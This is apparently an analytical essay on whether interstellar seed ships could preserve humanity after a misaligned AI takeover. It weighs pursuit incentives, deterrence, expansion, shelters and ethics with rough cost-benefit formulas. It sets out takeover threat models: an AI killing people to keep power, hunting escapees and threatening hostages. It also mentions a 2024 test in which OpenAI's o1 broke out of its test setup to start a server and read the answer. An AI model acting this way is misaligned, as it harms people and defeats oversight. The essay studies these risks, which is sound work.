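Settlers who escaped one superintelligence could build another, and the AI they had fled could foresee this and pursue them. It might also start spreading through space earlier than it otherwise would, to leave them nowhere to settle. An AI that was already claiming the whole galaxy might not pursue them separately, while one that had no goals beyond the Earth might send a single weapon after them without expanding.

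### Reasons to pursue a seed

The main reason for a misaligned AI to chase the seeds is to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument about people who stay on Earth in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that people who have just built one superintelligence can probably build another, which could be a match for the first even if they are not. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart for raw materials than to protect all its machinery against whatever they built next, or to watch them while they kept trying to get around the surveillance.

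A commenter on the essay replied that guarding people would take few resources, because several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with a human body and could also run people's housing and equipment. This is a good reply for people on Earth, but it applies poorly to a seed because guards on Earth could not watch or stop a distant ship in time. The AI would first have to catch the ship.

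A seed's payload affects how threatening it looks. An archive cannot build anything. A hundred adults with frozen embryos might need generations before they could make a computer chip. But an embryo ship would arrive with an AI able to do original science, and digital minds with a fast replicator could build a large industry within decades. A misaligned AI would therefore have the most reason to destroy the seeds that could restart humanity fastest.

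Soares's other argument is about resources. An AI that cared nothing for people would still use the sunlight and living matter they depend on. It could both mine asteroids and strip the Earth. His test is whether something holds more energy than the AI would spend getting it. The Earth's plants and animals do, but a ship in flight does not. The ship carrying a hundred adults weighs 10,000 tonnes. By a rough estimate, if the AI could burn all of it like oil, it would recover less than a millionth of the energy needed to launch even a light pursuer at half the speed of light. It could get 10,000 tonnes of the same materials from the nearest asteroid.

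An AI that wants resources has no reason to chase the ship itself. It might want the star where the ship stops, but then it would take that star whether or not anyone lived there.

### Comparing the cost of a chase with the harm a seed could do

An AI that weighed only costs and benefits would chase a seed if:

p × H > C

Here C is the value of the resources spent on the pursuer, H is the harm that the seed's descendants could do, and p is how much the chase would lower the chance of that harm.

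The light pursuer needs about 10²¹ joules, more than the world now uses in a year, so an AI might not be able to supply that much energy in the first months after a takeover. The AI could usually wait, since most seeds that people can build would not get far in the meantime. Once it had a complete Dyson swarm, it could collect that much energy from the Sun in about three millionths of a second.

Suppose the harm is the loss of a single star like the Sun, which will shine for about another five billion years:

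H ≈ (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) × (1.6 × 10¹⁷ s) ≈ 6 × 10⁴³ joules

The chase is then worthwhile if it has better than about a 1 in 60 billion trillion chance of saving the star. A pursuer that carried a 500-tonne replicator would cost thousands of times more, but the required chance would still be minute. (These are estimates from the figures above.)

The harm could be much greater than the loss of one star. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how people might govern space, describes how a single rogue settlement could harm everyone else. It could race to seize territory and waste resources on ever faster probes, cause suffering on an enormous scale, or, if physics allows it, trigger the vacuum collapse that Ord fears. An AI that cared nothing about suffering would still want to prevent the race and the collapse.

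However, a rival superintelligence built by settlers would start far behind. If the misaligned AI began taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm when a seed left at 0.1c, it could finish about 11 years before the seed reached Proxima Centauri. The AI's advantage in resources makes its defeat very unlikely, though probably more likely than 1 in 60 billion trillion.

Taken literally, the calculation would justify almost any precaution, because an AI with a whole universe to lose could imagine countless remote dangers. It would have to prioritize, and a small ship might be a low priority. But a launch would at least draw the AI's attention to this danger, because it would know that somebody had left.

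### Indifference, slight kindness and trade

A misaligned AI would also lose very little by leaving a seed alone. Sandberg estimates that the reachable universe contains about 10²² stars, so an AI that expected to claim all of them would give up one part in 10²² by letting settlers keep one.

Paul Christiano made a similar point about the Earth in a reply to Soares. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a faint preference about people, for or against, would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on causes such as protecting nature. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* adds that competition would barely reduce such small amounts of kindness. Whether an AI had any would depend on the quirks of how its mind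 formed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, thinks it doesn't matter how little an AI would lose by sparing people if it has no wish to spare them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that an AI would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its sunlight by leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for the Earth. That is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily hand over. *Resources for Chapter 5*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats their view that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount.

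The main disagreement is over whether a misaligned AI would care at all about keeping people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to do so, either because it cared slightly or because someone else gave it a reason to. One commenter put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover has about a 25 percent chance of killing everyone and would kill about half of all people on average. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

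His breakdown of the causes of death is more useful for judging a seed than his totals. People could die as a side effect of the AI's industry, because killing them helped it gain or keep power, or because it wanted them dead. A tiny motive to spare people could be enough to prevent deaths from industry, since he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. He doubts such a small motive would prevent many deaths from the other two causes.

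A seed would escape the AI's industrial expansion for as long as it stayed ahead of it. But the AI might still destroy the seed to keep its power, and slight kindness towards humans offers little protection from that. The same AI could keep people alive in shelters on Earth and destroy a ship that had left. It might also never pursue the ship. Greenblatt points out that even a very capable agent may neglect its smallest priorities. He is discussing sparing people, but the same could be true of hunting them.

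The timing of the launch might affect how the AI saw it. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt's middle cases because he expects people to fight back, so a takeover would end in either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, a ship that left during the fighting would look like part of the resistance. One that left years earlier might look less threatening, but only if the builders' files did not describe it as a way to outlive the AI.

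Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs, each of which needs to grow faster than the others. Greenblatt likewise warns that slight kindness toward humans might not be enough in such a race. The conflict could help a seed escape, because AIs fighting for the solar system might have no energy to spare for a chase. But any of them might still launch a pursuer, either for fear that the seed would join a rival or to claim the seed's destination.

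Trade is a weaker reason to hope that the AI would spare the settlers. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, but Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the less productive side continues to exist. It does not show that people can produce more with their sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them. Settlers several light years away would have even less to sell.

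The colonists could promise never to build another superintelligence, which the AI might value more than their labour, but the AI would have trouble checking that they kept the promise. Forethought gives the example of two people in different galaxies who agree to run certain programs for each other. One could cheat for two million years before the other found out, and even then the agreed programs might look the same from outside as any others. News from Proxima Centauri takes only 4.2 years to arrive, but a promise never to run something on a hidden computer would be just as hard to verify.

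A guard could enforce the promise. Forethought proposes that people put a "nightwatchman" on every probe they send to the stars. This would be a superintelligence strong enough to control the new colony but limited to enforcing a few rules, and it would let no further probes leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. A misaligned AI could send a similar guard after the seed instead of a weapon, which would leave the settlers alive but under the control of the AI they had tried to escape.

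*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an AI that keeps humanity going within a fixed share of resources and could treat people very well inside those limits. A ship that left without permission would be taking resources outside that share, so such an AI might bring it back or guard it, with no wish to harm anyone on board.

A few AIs might also want the seed intact so that they could copy the brains of the people on it. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store such copies and sell them to aliens. An AI that had already copied everyone on Earth would gain little from copying a few thousand more people. But if it had killed everyone there without copying them, the people on the seed would be the only ones left to copy.

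### Whether a launch would make the AI expand sooner

Armstrong and colleagues proposed that a mass expansion can prevent escapes, in a discussion of police chasing criminals in deep space and powerful groups trying to control weaker ones. They assume that a group can fully use new resources as it acquires them, which would make both escape and expansion fairly easy. Who controls what may therefore depend on who expands first.

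After a takeover, an AI would control the launch sites, so it could stop further escapes without a mass expansion into space. It would need such an expansion only against seeds that had already left, or that it suspected had left. Even then, expanding in every direction would make sense mainly if it did not know where a seed was heading, since one pursuer or one occupied star would be enough if it did.

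The number of places an AI would have to check grows quickly, so an AI that meant to act would do better to act early. Sandberg's figure of 0.004 stars per cubic light year implies that a seed travelling at 0.1c could be near any of about 17 stars after 100 years, and any of about 17,000 after 1,000 years.

Secrecy can backfire, because the AI might send a single pursuer after a seed it could track but have reason to occupy every nearby star if the seed were well hidden. The slow archives that are easiest to hide could not build a rival, however, so the risk of provoking a wide expansion is greatest with several fast seeds, or with one discovered seed that makes the AI suspect there are others.

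### AIs that would expand anyway

An AI that wants as many resources as possible already has a reason to expand into space. Each year it waits, it permanently loses access to about three galaxies. Those galaxies hold more than a trillion stars, if the 10²² reachable stars Sandberg estimates are spread evenly among the reachable galaxies. A seed that claimed 17 nearby stars would add almost nothing to that loss. The energy needed for expansion is also unlikely to hold such an AI back, if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that a finished Dyson swarm could supply it in hours.

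A misaligned AI might still delay its longest voyages so that it could make them faster. But if it followed Sandberg's strategy of gathering resources from nearby stars first, it would soon reach the stars a seed would probably be heading for, whether or not anyone had launched one.

Even a patient AI might expand early. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2016), Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic consider a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible in total. The same energy can do up to about 10³⁰ times more computing in a colder universe, so the civilisation should save nearly all its energy for the distant future. But it would first expand to collect enough raw material, so by the time it became inactive, it would already control the places where a seed could stop.

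### AIs that might expand only because of the seed

A launch matters much more if the AI has no interest in expanding into space. Christiano mentions one that cares about turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Such an AI might kill everyone on Earth and never leave. A seed would then be extremely valuable, because it would only need to get away from Earth. But launching it would also give the AI its first reason to leave, since the settlers might one day build something that could threaten the Earth.

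The settlers would pose a real threat to an AI that had confined itself to the Earth if their replicators could build a Dyson swarm within decades, because they would then have far more energy than it did. The AI could send one pursuer, build its own Dyson swarm for defence, or settle nearby stars so that nobody else could, with each response involving more expansion than the last.

Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would be content with so little. He argues that if a company built one that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model gained access to the machine running the test, started the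 server and read out the answer. Yudkowsky doesn't think an easily satisfied AI is permanently safe either, because it might build a more ambitious successor as an easy way to reach its modest goals.

These arguments make contented AIs less likely but do not rule them out, since an AI could persist at a task without wanting the whole universe. Greenblatt allows that an AI might not want a fast industrial expansion, perhaps because it dislikes change. But if several AIs held power, he expects expansion to go ahead as long as some wanted it and the others did not stop them.

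A launch could cause an AI that would otherwise stay in the solar system to expand, endangering the seed and any other life within the AI's reach. If, to use invented figures, 10% of takeovers produced such an AI and half of those AIs responded to a seed by expanding, the launch would cause an expansion in 5% of takeovers.

A launch might also harm people left on Earth. An AI that had tolerated them because they seemed harmless would now have evidence that some of them were trying to escape. It could kill them to prevent another launch or guard them much more closely. This risk is greatest if the AI would otherwise have let them live.

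### What the builders would leave behind

A seed project could help a misaligned AI even before the AI reacted to the launch. An archive sent on an ordinary rocket requires no new infrastructure, but a fast ship needs a vast launcher or a factory that can make its engine and fuel. After a takeover, the AI would control this infrastructure and could use the same launcher to send a pursuer after the seed.

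Of everything the launch project might leave behind, self-copying factories would help the AI most. If the AI's solar collectors doubled in area every year, inheriting 1,000 square kilometres of them from the project, instead of starting with 1 square kilometre, would save it ten years. That would cut the seed's head start from 30 years to 20, so a pursuer at 0.5c would catch a seed travelling at 0.1c about 2.5 light years from Earth instead of 3.75 (an estimate using the interception formula).

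The builders could take the launcher apart after using it. That would delay the AI, but not by much if it had the designs and the machines that built the first one. The builders could also use a ship that carried its whole engine away, though the factory would remain. If companies had already built similar factories on the Moon for other purposes, as Musk hopes to, the seed project would add much less to what the AI inherited.

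### Rival groups racing to launch

Other people would also respond to a project like this. A country with self-copying factories in space could soon have far more energy than its neighbours. If its factories doubled every year, a rival that started four years later would need 16 times as many factories as the first country started with to catch up. The neighbours might also fear that the country would use a launch laser against them.

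Sandberg says such rivalry could make launches worse as well as earlier. Once every group's probes can travel at the same maximum speed, launching first becomes more tempting. Groups may then send probes that are quite likely to fail, hoping that a competitor's fails instead. A richer group can push a poorer one into accepting unreliable probes and bad destinations while taking the safe ones for itself.

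Sources disagree about how much a race would waste in the long run. *Relativistic Colonization* predicts that rivals would burn much of the reachable universe as rocket fuel. It describes a probe that gathers material and copies itself in flight. Such a probe could take most of a galaxy even if a simpler probe had arrived thousands of years earlier, because the simpler one would have to spread from star to star. Every group would therefore have a reason to keep putting resources into better probes. A commenter concluded that one authority should be in charge before powerful space technology exists, but its author preferred to work out what kind of coordination could prevent the waste. Sandberg found that the fuel needed for the highest practical speeds would be very small compared with everything a civilisation could reach, but he still thinks groups must agree on rules before they are too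 far apart to enforce any.

For people trying to launch before a takeover, the more urgent danger is that governments on Earth will rush. A government that learned of a rival's seed might fear that only the rival's citizens and culture would survive. To catch up, it could hand more of the design to its most capable AI and skip the years of checking that might find sabotage. It could also push its AI companies to move faster, bringing the takeover closer.

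A joint project would remove much of the reason to race, but more people, in more countries, would know where the seed was going. A secret project would be harder for a future AI to trace, but neighbouring countries that found out about it might mistake it for a weapons programme.

### Using the seed as a deterrent

A seed might protect people on Earth if the AI expected its descendants to retaliate. For this to work, the threat would have to outweigh everything the AI gained by killing people:

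p₁ × H > B

B is that gain, H is the harm the seed could do, and p₁ is the chance that it would succeed despite the AI's best efforts to stop it.

The AI's gain from killing everyone, B, is far larger than the energy needed to launch a pursuer. Even if the AI gained only the sunlight that falls on the Earth, it would get about 2.7 × 10³⁴ joules over five billion years, or 27 trillion times the energy needed to launch the light pursuer. If a seed were just dangerous enough to deter the AI, a chase that removed more than an estimated one part in 27 trillion of that danger would be worth the energy. Almost any seed able to deter the AI would therefore be worth chasing, unless the AI had practically no chance of stopping it.

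The settlers' threat to retaliate is also hard to believe. Once everyone on Earth was dead, an attack would gain the settlers nothing and could reveal their location. They could instead leave retaliation to a machine that automatically built a rival superintelligence if it lost contact with Earth, but then a broken antenna could set it off. If vacuum collapse is possible, no AI could ignore the threat of it, but it would kill the settlers too.

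The AI could make threats of its own. Christiano notes that a weaker AI might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threats. The misaligned AI could offer to spare people on Earth only if the crew turned back or revealed their course. The crew might have to cut off contact before launch to avoid hearing such an offer.

### Warning other civilisations

In 2025 the economist James Miller proposed a deterrent that would use existing radio transmitters instead of a ship. People would warn any aliens listening that Earth could soon produce a misaligned superintelligence, and tell them never to run or build anything based on later signals from Earth. Miller thinks such an AI could spread fastest by sending instructions for building a copy of itself, since these would travel at the speed of light.

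The warning to aliens is meant to influence the AI on Earth even if none of them hear it. If aliens were on their guard, the AI would gain less from a takeover, so it might be less willing to risk one. The message would also ask aliens to treat an AI well if it had treated its creators well. Miller suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, because the AI could not be sure that nobody there had heard until about five million years had passed without a reply.

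Critics objected that the aliens are too far away, that nobody knows where they are and that the signal would take too much energy. By a rough estimate, a transmitter like the former Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico would deliver one photon to each square metre of Andromeda about every 18 years, so listeners there would need gigantic receivers. A supporter replied that the plan could work even so, just as shouting from a window might stop an attacker who cannot tell whether the police are outside.

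But the attacker in that comparison knows that police exist. The AI would be uncertain about aliens with or without a message, and it could estimate how faint the signal was. The promise of good treatment is also weak, because it depends on aliens who haven't agreed to it. The plan might even encourage expansion. Sandberg advises a civilisation that expects alien competitors to send its probes out to the distance beyond which the competitors would arrive first. An AI that believed aliens had been warned about it might want more resources for defence, and sooner.

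The message does little harm compared with a seed, though. Nothing can overtake it, it leaves the AI no new factories, and people could send it with equipment they already have. It might make the senders look foolish, and aliens who believed it might distrust a trustworthy AI built later. It would not help people survive unless the AI changed its mind.

### Likely responses by goal

Nobody has studied how different AIs would respond to a seed, so these entries are judgements based on the arguments above. They assume that the AI knows about the launch and that the seed carries more than an archive.

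| What the AI wants | Likely response to the seed | Would the launch make it expand sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| As many resources as possible | occupies the seed's destination, and may destroy the ship as a possible rival | hardly, because it would leave anyway |
| The most computing over the whole future | the same, before it settles down to wait | hardly |
| Only the Earth or the solar system, held securely | sends a pursuer if it thinks the settlers could build a rival | yes, especially if it cannot find the seed |
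| A small, fixed goal, with no concern about rivals | ignores it | probably not |
| Mainly other things, but with slight kindness towards people | leaves it alone or sends a guard, unless it looks dangerous | only if it would otherwise have stayed at home |
| To keep humanity within a fixed share of resources | brings it back or sends a guard | possibly, to stop people settling beyond their share |
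| To harm people or wipe them out | pursues it even at great cost | yes, if it would otherwise have stayed at home |
| To defeat other AIs | ignores it while busy, or attacks it to keep it from a rival | little, because the conflict already rewards fast growth |

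## Deciding whether a launch is worth its cost and risk

A launch that saves humanity from one AI could provoke another into killing people it would otherwise have left alone. To judge a particular proposal, a planner can estimate how likely it is that people will need the seed and that it will succeed, and then subtract the harm the project might do:

net benefit = v × (T × K × L × E × S) − R

- T is the chance of a takeover during the planning period.
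- K is the chance that the takeover kills everyone on Earth. If some people survive there, humanity does not depend on the seed.
- L is the chance that the seed leaves in time.
- E is the chance that the AI does not catch it, or leaves it alone.
- S is the chance that the seed then lives on.
- v is how much a surviving seed is worth compared with keeping the people on Earth and their future. It equals 1 for someone who cares only whether humanity survives.
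- R is the extra chance that the project itself leads to everyone on Earth dying, plus any harm elsewhere, measured on the same scale.

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier events having happened. This matters most for E, because an AI that has just killed everyone on Earth is less likely than other AIs to spare a ship.

In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) applies a similar test to space colonies. He multiplies the chance of losing Earth's population by the chance that a colony would survive without it, counting only the years when the colony is ready. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing Earth's population over a century, and a colony would have a 90 percent chance of surviving. A colony that was independent from the start would lower the risk of extinction by 0.90 percentage points, but one that took 30 years to become independent would lower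 it by only 0.63. With AI, delay would reduce the benefit much more if most of the danger came in the next few years, before any ship was ready.

### Two worked cases

The table applies the formula to an embryo ship travelling at 0.1c and to a cold archive travelling at Voyager's speed after a random change of course. It gives two versions of the ship because nobody can estimate its chances well. Every number is invented for illustration except the 25 percent, which is Greenblatt's guess. The planning period is 50 years, and v is 1.

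| | Embryo ship, cautious | Embryo ship, hopeful | Hidden archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover happens | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It kills everyone on Earth | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Seed leaves in time | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| AI misses it or leaves it alone | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Seed lives on, or someone uses it to bring people back | 10% | 50% | 1 in a million |
| Benefit before subtracting R | 0.005% | 0.6% | 0.0000036% |

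Modest changes to three guesses raise the ship's estimated value by a factor of 125. The guess about whether it leaves in time has the largest effect, a factor of ten. The archive's value depends almost entirely on whether a capable finder ever turns up, so making the archive faster or hiding it better would add little.

The project could do harm in at least three ways. It could hasten a takeover, for example by pushing governments to rely on AI they have not checked. The launch could provoke an AI that would have let people on Earth live. The ship's own AI could also turn on an Earth that was otherwise safe. The next table shows how likely each harm would have to be, by itself, to cancel the whole benefit.

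| Harm | Embryo ship, cautious | Embryo ship, hopeful | Hidden archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project raises the 20% chance of a takeover | by 0.02 percentage points | by 2.5 points | by 0.000014 points |
| After a takeover that people would have survived, the launch leads the AI to kill everyone | 1 time in 150 | 1 time in 12 | 1 time in 3.75 million |
| There is no takeover, but the ship's AI destroys the Earth | 1 time in 800 | 1 time in 64 | no AI on board |

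In the cautious case, the ship is therefore not worth launching unless its planners can rule out even very small risks, but in the hopeful case it could be worth launching despite some danger. The project can also do harm even if no ship launches. In the cautious case, 19 in 20 ships would not leave in time, but governments might already have rushed their AI programmes to build them.

The third harm matters because in four out of five cases in these examples, there is no takeover to escape. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that an AI loose in space could direct a large meteorite at the Earth or build a laser with a beam wider than the planet. A commenter replied that such a laser would be fragile, and that an AI defending the Earth could destroy it with a projectile, using few resources. That defence would work best before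 the AI in space had gathered far more energy than the Earth could supply.

People can also disagree about the value of v. Someone who thought a settlement raised by machines was worth a tenth as much as the future on Earth would divide the benefit by ten, which would then justify only a tenth as much added risk. The settlement is also worth less if its future is dangerous, so someone who expects fatal disasters to remain common has less reason to pay for a seed than someone who thinks the danger will soon pass.

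The archive's benefit is so small that no one could tell whether it outweighs the risk. Its supporters would do better to argue that a record of humanity is worth keeping even if nobody is ever revived from it.

### The same money spent on prevention

*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) supposes that assembling one interstellar ship would take 10,000 rocket launches. At 100 tonnes each, the launches would lift a million tonnes. *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb, 2022) gives a price of $2,720 a kilogram for SpaceX's Falcon 9 and a target of $10 a kilogram for Starship. Getting the parts into orbit would therefore cost about $2.7 trillion at Falcon 9's price and $10 billion at Starship's target price.

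The embryo ship would be much lighter, at about 2,800 tonnes with its braking fuel, but accelerating it to 0.1c would take roughly $17 trillion worth of energy at five cents a kilowatt-hour, even with a perfect launcher. Cheaper rockets would hardly change that. At 0.01c, the energy would cost only about $50 billion, but the ship would be much easier to catch. (The energy costs are rough estimates.)

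Spending $17 trillion on preventing misalignment would match the cautious estimate for the ship if it lowered the chance of a takeover from 20 percent to only 19.98 percent, and the hopeful estimate if it lowered the chance to 17.5 percent. Prevention would also save the eight billion people on Earth, whom the ship would leave behind. Nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk, and AI safety researchers could not usefully spend trillions of dollars at once. But the first few billion would probably achieve more if spent on AI safety research than on a starship programme.

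The same comparison applies to the archive on a smaller scale. A $500 million archive would do as much good as spending that money on prevention if the spending lowered the chance of a takeover by one part in seven million.

Turyshev gives a general rule for choosing between a colony and an alternative. If neither has other benefits, the colony is worth its extra cost only if:

V × p × (q − e) > extra cost

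Here p is the chance of the disaster, q is the chance that the colony would save humanity from it, e is the chance that the alternative would, and V is the value placed on avoiding the loss. Suppose the colony costs a thousandth of V more than the alternative, which works half the time. A colony that works 90 percent of the time is worth building if the chance of disaster is above 0.25 percent. If the colony works 60 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 1 percent. If the alternative costs less and works at least as often as the colony, the colony has no advantage. On the hopeful estimate for the embryo ship, q is one in eight, so a cheaper programme that could prevent more than an eighth of fatal takeovers would be better.

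### Shelters on Earth

Underground shelters would also do little against a hostile superintelligence. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argues that a refuge makes a difference only if a disaster happens, the people inside survive, and they can help civilisation recover when other survivors could not. He counts runaway AI among the "overkill" cases, in which a powerful enemy could easily kill any remaining survivors. Many other disasters do too little damage to make a refuge necessary. Submarine crews and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already provide some of the same protection.

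Beckstead could find only two kinds of disaster in which people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and the use of cobalt bombs (nuclear weapons designed to spread long-lasting radiation) for the same purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery*, which drew on his work, singled out the engineered pandemic but found better ways to deal with it than shelters. *Last Line of Defense*, a plan for shelters against mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules), similarly says that most efforts should go into preventing such a disaster, at least for now.

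Others think more highly of refuges. Jebari argues that permanently occupied, self-sufficient underground refuges could reduce the risk of extinction from a wide range of disasters, including ones nobody has thought of. *Islands as refuges* describes converted nuclear submarines as one of the most cost-effective options.

Shelters on Earth could be ready much sooner than a space colony, and their occupants would have air, water and normal gravity outside. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) find that a refuge in space offers exceptional isolation but can be very expensive unless it travels with missions that would fly anyway. A commenter on *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* points out that even after a terrible disaster, Earth would probably be easier to live on than Mars.

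Another argument for shelters is that a colony able to restart civilisation, even after a disaster that destroyed the shelters on Earth, would take so long to build that much of the danger might pass before it was ready. Meanwhile, people could keep improving the shelters, faster and for less money than they could build a colony. The strength of this argument depends on when a colony could become independent and when disasters are most likely, both of which are uncertain. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Mars colony would take at least 100 years to be able to feed a million people. But a space programme may win political support more easily than a shelter with room for only a few.

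### Disasters that do not give chase

Launching a seed is easier to justify as protection against disasters other than AI, because nothing would pursue it. A virus on Earth would not reach a ship that left before the outbreak, so E would be close to 100 percent.

How much this is worth depends on whose forecasts the planner believes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives a yearly chance of extinction from biological catastrophe of 0.02286 percent from experts' forecasts and 0.00016 percent from superforecasters'. Over 50 years, these come to about 1.1 percent and 0.008 percent. If E were 100 percent and the hopeful embryo ship's other chances stayed the same, the ship would add about 0.3 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival on the experts' figure, which is almost half its benefit against AI, and 0.002 points on the superforecasters' figure.

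Natural disasters give people a reason to leave Earth eventually, but not to hurry. The traditional estimate for an asteroid impact that causes human extinction is about 1 in 100 million a year, so the risk over a century is about one in a million. The philosopher Ian Stoner, quoted in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (Gottlieb 2019), jokes that blankets would have saved the dinosaurs without a space programme. Gottlieb replies that the real alternative to a space programme is a huge series of bunkers stocked for thousands of years, which makes the choice harder.

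An archive meant for these disasters should be easy to find, so planners could cheaply send a marked one as well as a hidden one.

### Whether settling space adds risk

So far, R has included only harm from the project itself. A successful seed could also lead to a galaxy full of settlements, and philosophers disagree about whether this would make humanity safer.

In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that colonising space could make annihilation more likely. Settlers on different worlds would evolve or redesign themselves into different species, with their own languages, values and ways of thinking, and would struggle to trust each other. One world's defences would look to another like preparations for attack. On Earth, governments and police keep such fears in check, but no government could work across interstellar distances.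 A ship sent at a quarter of the speed of light in 2018 would reach the planet Gliese 581 d in 2098, and news of its arrival would not get back until 2118. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because it would be hard to tell which of so many civilisations had attacked. A longer paper by Torres, quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), concludes that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable".

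In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Cirkovic (2018) replied that interstellar war is nearly a contradiction in terms, because an invader would face enormous delays and supply problems, the defenders could destroy whatever it had come for, and billions of undefended stars would be easier to take. He expects people to diversify on Earth anyway, where their enemies would be much closer, and says preventing this would require repressive control. He also doubts that beings no longer shaped by natural selection would keep our aggression.

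Cirkovic has the better argument about wars over resources, but he is less convincing about aggression, since the wars Torres describes could begin with fear between peaceful neighbours. Cirkovic's case for a peaceful galaxy also makes an exception for opponents with hugely unequal technology, which would include settlers and a superintelligence, so it offers no reassurance about the AI the settlers were fleeing.

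In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) finds it plausible, as Ord does, that settling space would not protect people from AI, but he still counts its protection against other disasters as a benefit. He also considers six dangers that the political scientist Daniel Deudney expects from settling space, among them more violent wars, totalitarian rule and looser restraints on dangerous technology. For example, the technology for deflecting asteroids could also aim them at the Earth. Gottlieb answers that bases around the solar system would make it easier to stop asteroids that were already on course to hit the Earth naturally. He doubts that settlers would relax about superintelligence, because they would know that distance did not protect them. If pressed, he would favor settling space, but without much confidence.

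His 2022 paper is more worrying for a seed. In it, he warns that the settlements most likely to cause enormous suffering are those built in a hurry during a crisis, or by a totalitarian government to secure its own future. A last-minute escape from AI would fit the first description, and a government that wanted only its own citizens to survive might fit the second.

### Children and captives

In *Humanity should colonize space in order to survive*, Szocik (2021) supports saving the species but thinks the ethical problems may rule out embryo ships. Parents normally make decisions on a child's behalf and live with the results. The people who sent an embryo ship would be dead or light years away when the children were born, and only machines would be there to notice if the children were miserable. The builders would also have chosen the children's values if, as Edwards expects, the androids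 pass on whatever values their programmers gave them.

According to Edwards, Szocik thinks settlers have a right to some assurance about their quality of life. Edwards answers that embryo colonists would grow up in a living world with food, air and warmth, and would be more secure than children in a sealed base on the Moon. But he assumes astronomers would have thoroughly mapped the nearest planets before launch, and people fleeing a takeover might not have time for that.

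One could also answer that the launch does not wrong these children if their lives are worth living, because they would otherwise never exist. But some of their lives might not be worth living. In the cautious case, nine in ten ships that the AI did not stop would still fail. If half of those failures came after children had been born, four or five groups of children would be doomed for every settlement that lasted. Adult volunteers could at least consent for themselves, although their children could not.

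Szocik also objects that many embryos might stay frozen forever. Edwards suggests sending eggs and sperm instead, which would solve that problem but not the problem of consent.

Capture could be worse than failure. An AI could keep copies of digital minds running indefinitely, whereas a human crew would eventually die. The builders could make the ship erase the minds if anything boarded it, but a false alarm would then kill everyone aboard. In the cautious case, if the AI made its captives suffer in 1 percent of the captures that followed a fatal takeover, the launch would have no net benefit for anyone who considered that suffering two and a half times as bad as extinction.

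A successful settlement could also increase suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* points out that preventing extinction makes a future more likely but often does little to make it good. The group's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* lists the spread of wild animals among the ways settlers could multiply suffering, and Edwards's missions would take animals along on purpose.

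### When to stop

Under the cautious estimates, a planner should not start building a fast ship, because nobody could show that the project raised the chance of a takeover by less than 0.02 percentage points. Independent reviewers would first need evidence that the ship's chances of success were closer to the hopeful estimates. For the embryo ship, that evidence would include healthy mammals grown from embryos and raised by machines, and a closed habitat that had run for years without outside supplies. If the animals fell ill or behaved abnormally, the planner should stop before trying the method on children.

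The planner should also stop if the ship needs an AI that outside reviewers cannot confidently clear. METR's reviewers could not confidently clear even Anthropic's existing models. If a rival government responds by speeding up its own AI programme, that is another reason to cancel, even if the ship is nearly ready. The planner should also cancel if a credible forecast puts the point of no return before the earliest possible launch, since the money could still go to prevention.

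Good news about AI could also count against a launch. If researchers concluded that a takeover had only a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, instead of 25 percent, the ship would be needed less often and more people would be alive for a provoked AI to harm. In the cautious case, the launch would do more harm than good if it led the AI to kill everyone in just 1 in 950 of the takeovers that people would otherwise have survived.

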